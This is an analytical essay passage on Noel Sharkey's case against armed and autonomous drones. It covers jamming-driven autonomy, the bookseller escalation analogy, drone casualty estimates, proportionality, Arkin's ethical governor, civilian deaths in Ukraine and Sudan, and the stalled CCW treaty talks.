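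Sharkey's example of military necessity was the bombing near St. Lô in Normandy. In July 1944, American bombers heavily bombed a strip of countryside near the town so that ground troops could break through the German line. General Omar Bradley did not warn the French civilians there because a warning would also have reached the Germans. Lawyers use "military necessity" more narrowly, and it does not excuse an attack that the law forbids. But Sharkey was predicting what commanders would do, and he thought the law itself might allow an exception in an extreme case. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

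### What happens when the enemy cuts the link

In Sharkey's thought experiment, state B jams the links to state A's drones, and state A releases them to fight autonomously. The reasoning goes like this:

1. State A has drones that can select and attack targets alone, but it keeps a person in charge of them.
2. State B jams the radio and satellite links, so the operators can neither see what the drones see nor give them orders.
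3. State A can now stop using the drones, and perhaps lose the war, or let them continue without operators.
4. Its commanders decide that necessity leaves them no choice and release the drones.

Much depends on the first step, because a government cannot use a capability it has not built. The important decision therefore comes in peacetime, when a promise to keep people in control is easy to make. The third step is less certain, because state A may be able to protect or replace the link.

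The war in Ukraine has tested this reasoning. Heavy jamming often breaks the connection between pilot and drone, and both sides have used onboard guidance. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, another of ICRAC's founders, explains how some Ukrainian drones work. A person chooses a target, such as a tank or a soldier, and decides when to attack. The drone then tracks the target in the changing picture and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts off the operator. Once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if the soldier surrenders or a civilian comes near.

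A Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in what appears to have been a test. It carried a small Nvidia computer of a type the company does not sell to Russia but which is easy to get from resellers, according to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). As Sparrow understands the reports, people had chosen propane tanks as the kind of target, picked a petrol station and launched the drone towards it. The drone recognised the tanks and tried to crash into them.

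The New York Times reported this as a fully autonomous attack. Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, was not sure it was, because people had already made most of the choices. The drone arguably selected its own target, since nobody pointed out a particular tank, but it had little to choose from. It was closer to the BLU-108's heat-seeking warheads than to a machine that roams and selects people to kill. Sparrow also points out that the Israeli Harpy has long been able to circle over an area and dive at any air defence radar that is switched on.

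In the summary of its latest yearbook, SIPRI (2026) lists autonomous weapon systems and drone swarms among the weapons "now being routinely used in armed conflicts". This does not show how often a drone picks its own target, because some people count any missile that guides itself after launch as autonomous, while others reserve the word for machines with much more freedom.

Jamming has pushed both armies in the direction Sharkey predicted, but they have also found other ways to deal with it. Ukraine uses drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control. Russia is developing jamming-resistant navigation. Links can also fail without enemy action. In November 2026 new speed restrictions on Starshield, an American satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian operations, and after three days every mission that relied on the service had reportedly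 failed. Even without jamming, a state that depends on a foreign company's satellites has a reason to want drones that can finish a mission on their own.

In these cases, machines gained independence gradually, through small improvements to guidance that each solved a practical problem. Sharkey had expected this in 2008, when he wrote that autonomous weapons would probably arrive "piecemeal and leave us sleepwalking" into a moral minefield.

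### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

Once both sides automate, their programs will interact. Sharkey complained in 2011 that countries were adopting military robots without discussing how this would happen. He illustrated the danger with two booksellers whose programs each set the price of the same book based on the other's price.

One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, just enough to be cheaper. The other set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and would need to buy it from the first seller to fill an order. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the higher price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. Starting from $50, the price after *n* rounds is 50 × 1.268ⁿ, which is about $540 after ten rounds, more than $60,000 after thirty and $23.7 million after about fifty-five.

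Both programs worked correctly, and each followed a rule that made sense if the other seller behaved normally. The result was absurd only because the two multipliers, multiplied together, came to more than 1. If the second seller had added just 0.1 per cent, the price would have slowly fallen. Someone who saw both rules could have worked this out in a minute, but each seller knew only their own.

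Opposing armies are in the same position, and they have much stronger reasons to keep their software secret. They cannot test their systems together before a war. If each side's program answers an attack with a slightly larger one, the fighting could escalate rapidly, even though each rule looks cautious and neither government wants escalation. People might also have only seconds to notice, whereas the booksellers had many chances to check their prices.

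The analogy is weaker in other respects. A price can keep rising without using up resources, but drones run out of fuel and ammunition, and destroyed drones cannot fire back. Escalation also requires a program that responds to the other side's actions by doing more, which drones that follow one tank or look for propane tanks do not do. The comparison fits better where software automatically answers an attack, for example if two swarms fight each other or a defence system can order strikes on the place the enemy fired from. Even there, a limit on the number of shots would stop the cycle, just as a maximum price would have stopped the booksellers. However, a strike cannot be undone, unlike an absurd price that a seller corrects before anyone buys the book.

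## What armed drones mean for civilians

Sharkey objected to armed drones mainly because they kill civilians. Human crews approved the strikes he criticised, so his evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft. His claims about autonomous weapons were predictions.

### Counting the dead in Pakistan

In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey cited Pakistani press reports that drones had killed fourteen al-Qaeda leaders and perhaps more than 600 civilians, but he added that nobody knew the true figures. Civilians make up about 98 per cent of the deaths in these reports, but the count omits ordinary fighters, whom an attacker in an armed conflict may also target. It therefore cannot show how well the crews told fighters from civilians.

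In January 2011 he gave a much lower share, telling a Royal Society meeting that, by credible estimates, one in three casualties of drone attacks was a civilian, as Sauer notes in *Guardian* (2012), a post on ICRAC's website. A year earlier, Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, had estimated a similar civilian share, 32 per cent, for drone deaths in Pakistan.

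Two years later, in the talk *ethical and IHL issues in military robotics*, Sharkey (2013) used figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that relied largely on press reports.

| Country and period | Strikes | People killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2004–2013 | 359 | 2,625–3,440 | 473–889 | 18–26% |
| Yemen, 2002–2013 | 70–86 | 374–1,077 | 72–171 | 16–19% |
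| Somalia, 2007–2013 | 10–23 | 58–170 | 11–57 | 19–34% |

The shares divide the low civilian estimate by the low total, and the high estimate by the high total. For Pakistan, only dividing the highest civilian count by the lowest total supports "one in three", giving 34 per cent. Dividing the lowest civilian count by the highest total gives 14 per cent. Sharkey's figure may still have been reasonable in 2011, since the Bureau's count includes two more years of strikes. The Bureau did not count at least 1,700 of the dead in Pakistan as civilians. Many of them were presumably the ordinary fighters missing from the earlier comparison, although some may have been civilians whom no reporter identified.

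US officials gave far lower figures. In June 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said the strikes had not caused a single collateral death in nearly a year. In 2016 the government estimated that its strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians and about 2,400 to 2,600 combatants, a civilian share of 3 to 4 per cent. The 2016 figures cover several countries and a later period, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

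Estimates of civilian deaths depend on who counts as a fighter. Once officials allowed attacks on unidentified armed men who behaved like militants, they often did not know whom they had killed. Local people might tell reporters that a dead fighter was a civilian, or be afraid to call him anything else. Sharkey's figure of "one in three" is near the top of the plausible range, and the official figures are hard to check because the government kept its evidence secret.

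### Safer than which alternative?

Kenneth Anderson's claim that drones are more discriminating could be true even if a quarter of the dead were civilians, because bombers or a ground offensive in the same valleys might have killed more. A drone crew can also wait until the children have left a house before firing.

To test the claim, researchers would have to compare drone strikes with raids and crewed air strikes against similar targets, in similar places and under the same rules for opening fire. They would also have to count the attacks that happened only because drones were available. Suppose a government carries out ten drone strikes that kill two civilians each, where it would otherwise have launched one raid that killed ten. Each strike kills far fewer civilians than the raid would have, but the total number of civilian deaths doubles.

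Lawrence Lewis, an American military analyst, compared drone strikes with strikes by crewed jets, using classified data on Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. According to the Guardian in 2013, he found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties. The finding is not conclusive, because the data cover only one year of one war and outsiders cannot check them. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that a precise missile and a good camera are enough to protect civilians.

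Civilian deaths also have political effects. The counterinsurgency expert David Kilcullen, quoted in the Carnegie Council essay, told Congress in 2009 that strikes often caused anger that "coalesces the population around the extremists". If he is right, even a strike that kills its intended target may strengthen the other side.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

A casualty count cannot show whether a particular strike was proportionate, because proportionality in law depends on what the attacker expected beforehand. In Sharkey's argument, the commander must decide whether the number of civilians likely to die is excessive compared with the military value of killing the target, weighted by the probability that the target is there.

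Each quantity is uncertain. If a tip passes through three people and each is right four times out of five, *p* is 0.8³, or about one half. Sharkey argued that a commander should measure *V* by how the military outcome would differ without the attack, which nobody can observe. Even someone who knew all three numbers would have no common unit for comparing them, and the law does not specify how many children's lives the death of one insurgent is worth.

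Sharkey cites the investigative journalist Seymour Hersh's account of a CIA strike that killed three scrap collectors instead of bin Laden. The case shows how these uncertainties combine. It was primarily a failure of identification, since the men's deaths brought no military advantage to weigh. But proportionality made the mistake more tempting. When a target is extremely valuable, the expected advantage of a strike can look large even if the chance of having the right person is small, so commanders may accept the weakest evidence when they are hunting the most wanted people.

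In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) distinguished an "easy" proportionality problem, which software can help with, from a "hard" one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon so that it does less damage. The US military already had a program for this, called "bugsplat". In Sharkey's example, such a program might reduce deaths at a school of 200 children to fifty. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack near the school at all.

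Sharkey concluded that machines cannot solve the hard problem of weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because a computer needs a precise specification and the law does not provide one. But human commanders have no specification either, and Sharkey acknowledged that they make such decisions almost daily by subjective judgment, even though he called the calculation impossible. The lack of a specification therefore rules out machines only if it also rules out human commanders.

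Modern learning systems make this gap in the argument more important. Without writing down a formula, engineers could train one on experienced officers' past decisions, and it might predict fairly well what those officers would do. It would also reproduce their mistakes, and it might fail badly in situations unlike its training examples.

Sharkey's stronger reason for keeping a human in charge is responsibility. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, the commander can blame the programmer, who can blame the manufacturer or the officials who approved the weapon, and any of them might claim that someone had tampered with it. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, another American law professor, replied that trials after the fact are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on them could block machines that would save civilians. Sharkey answered that more civilians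 would be in danger without accountability.

The history of piloted drones weakens Sharkey's side of this comparison. A court can try an officer, but that gives villagers little protection if the government keeps the strike secret. Autonomy would make it even harder to hold someone responsible, because even a court with all the evidence might not find one person who had made the fatal decision.

### Recognising a civilian

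Sharkey argues that machines struggle to tell civilians from combatants because their sensors are too weak, programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, and the machines do not understand what is happening around them.

Sharkey wrote that cameras and heat sensors might detect a human being, but not much more. British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. Even with better sensors, a weapon would still have to interpret what it detects. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, can check whether a signal belongs to a friendly force, but not whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Sharkey also imagined children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. The rifles would make the children look like fighters, and correctly identifying the insurgents would not settle whether anyone should shoot them.

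A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether that person is one. A programmer could write that rule into a machine, but would have to decide how much doubt should stop it from firing. With a strict setting, the machine would hardly ever fire at insurgents without uniforms, while a looser one would let it shoot people whose status was uncertain.

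John Canning, the US Navy engineer, suggested avoiding the problem by letting machines attack only other machines and leaving human targets to humans. Sharkey objected that a person is usually holding the weapon, and that an enemy could trick the robot by putting weapons on a hospital roof. The proposal makes more sense at sea or in the air, where a target may be an uncrewed vehicle far from civilians.

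### Arkin's artificial conscience

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he had bet Sharkey a pint on the question. He started from how badly soldiers sometimes behave. A 2006 survey by the US Army's medical authorities had found disturbing attitudes towards civilians among troops in Iraq. A robot does not get angry or want revenge, and it does not have to shoot first to protect itself.

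With US Army funding, Arkin designed software that would turn the laws of war and a mission's orders into prohibitions and obligations, then block any attack that broke them. The Economist gave the example of a drone pursuing a car full of terrorists. If the car were overtaking a school bus, the drone would wait to attack until the car had passed the bus.

Arkin also gave the robot a form of "guilt", a number that rises after each apparent violation. The rule is:

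If *V*<sub>guilt</sub> > *Max*<sub>guilt</sub>, then *P*<sub>l-ethical</sub> = ∅

Here *Max*<sub>guilt</sub> is a fixed limit and *P*<sub>l-ethical</sub> is the set of lethal actions open to the robot. Once the number passes the limit, that set is empty and the robot stops firing. The robot relies on people to report violations, so the rule can prevent only further harm.

Sharkey objected to describing robots with words such as "guilt" and "compassion", which he feared would mislead politicians about what the machines could do. He borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for program labels that describe what researchers hope for rather than what the code does. Sharkey compared the guilt function to a thermostat. If the law makes a negligent care home owner install one, it will keep the residents warm, but nobody would call the device ethical.

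The comparison is fair, but it also supports Arkin's argument. The residents do stay warm, and a weapon could likewise spare civilians without feeling anything for them. Sharkey himself thought Arkin's work could have real value as a set of safety constraints. Arkin could therefore drop the moral language and still claim that such a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

Sharkey's more damaging objection was that Arkin's program had no sensors of its own and relied on other systems, which nobody had yet built, to identify people and objects. A rule against shooting civilians does not protect a civilian whom another program has already labelled a fighter. Remote pilots are also out of physical danger, so a force can avoid the need to shoot first while keeping a human in control.

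### What machines can recognise now

In 2011 Sharkey suggested that the systems needed for this might take "hundreds of years". A year later he thought machines might achieve limited discrimination in narrowly constrained circumstances within fifty years. He wrote that human-level discrimination might never be practical to compute, though he could not rule out a surprise.

Limited recognition arrived much sooner, as the self-guiding drones in Ukraine show. Recognition programs are trained on example pictures, so nobody has to define a tank for them. Larger AI models can describe a whole scene in words and often detect that a man in a photograph has raised his hands.

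Judging who is a fighter is harder, because appearance may not reveal whether someone carrying a rifle or a shovel is a farmer or an insurgent. Whoever prepares the training pictures must already know who is a fighter. Uniforms make the task easier, but they do not show whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight.

Even very accurate recognition can be dangerous where most people are civilians. In a town with 9,900 civilians and 100 fighters, a machine that classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly would identify 99 of the fighters but also mistake 99 civilians for fighters, so half of the people it selected for attack would be civilians.

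A soldier who wants to surrender may need someone on the other side to understand and respond. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up, the Wall Street Journal reported. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked to the Ukrainian lines. The crew had to decide that he meant it, call off the attack and find a way to answer. There is no known evidence that the self-guiding drones in Ukraine can do this.

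Sharkey badly underestimated how fast machines would learn to recognise objects. His doubts that machines can judge people have held up better, but after such rapid progress there is little reason to think the remaining problems will take centuries to solve. His bet with Arkin runs until about 2033.

### Civilian deaths in Ukraine and Sudan

Drones already kill far more civilians than the strikes Sharkey wrote about. In October 2026, short-range drones killed at least 68 civilians in Ukraine and injured 380, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. That was 19 per cent of all civilian casualties the mission recorded that month. Long-range weapons, which include both drones and missiles, killed another 177 people and injured 1,108. Russian authorities also reported civilian deaths in Russia and occupied Ukraine, most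 of which the mission could not verify.

Drones account for a much larger share of the deaths in Sudan, where the army is fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The war killed at least 2,230 civilians between January and October 2026, and drone strikes caused more than 1,630 of those deaths, about 73 per cent, according to UN figures in allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026) reports that the UN documented at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October and attributed the attacks to both sides. The strikes hit homes, markets, hospitals and water sources.

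The UN figures do not show whether people or machines chose the targets, but people probably chose most of them. Pilots steer most short-range drones in Ukraine through a camera, and long-range drones usually fly to coordinates that someone has entered. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July may be an exception. Better target recognition would not protect civilians whom an attacker wants to kill. In Sudan, UN investigators found that the warring parties had deliberately targeted civilians, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026).

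These deaths support Sharkey's fear that the spread of armed drones would endanger civilians. They cannot show whether autonomous weapons would be worse than piloted ones, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most of the drones that caused them.

### The attempt to agree a ban

Sharkey nevertheless made such a ban his main demand. It could be added to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already prohibits blinding lasers. Because a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, he thought states might not discuss a ban until the technology was ready, when it could be too late.

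States began discussing autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and after more than ten years they met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Of the 128 member states, 98 supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to a campaign group's count reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons. Israel also opposed a binding commitment, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

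*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, "protocol" had become "instrument", which left open whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

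A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, before states decide whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold concludes that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Sharkey already thought in 2012 that the most promising model was the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which campaigners and willing governments had secured without the United States, Russia or China. He believed the treaties had discouraged even countries that hadn't signed them from using the weapons, since there had been little substantial use afterwards. Russia has since used both types of weapon extensively in Ukraine.
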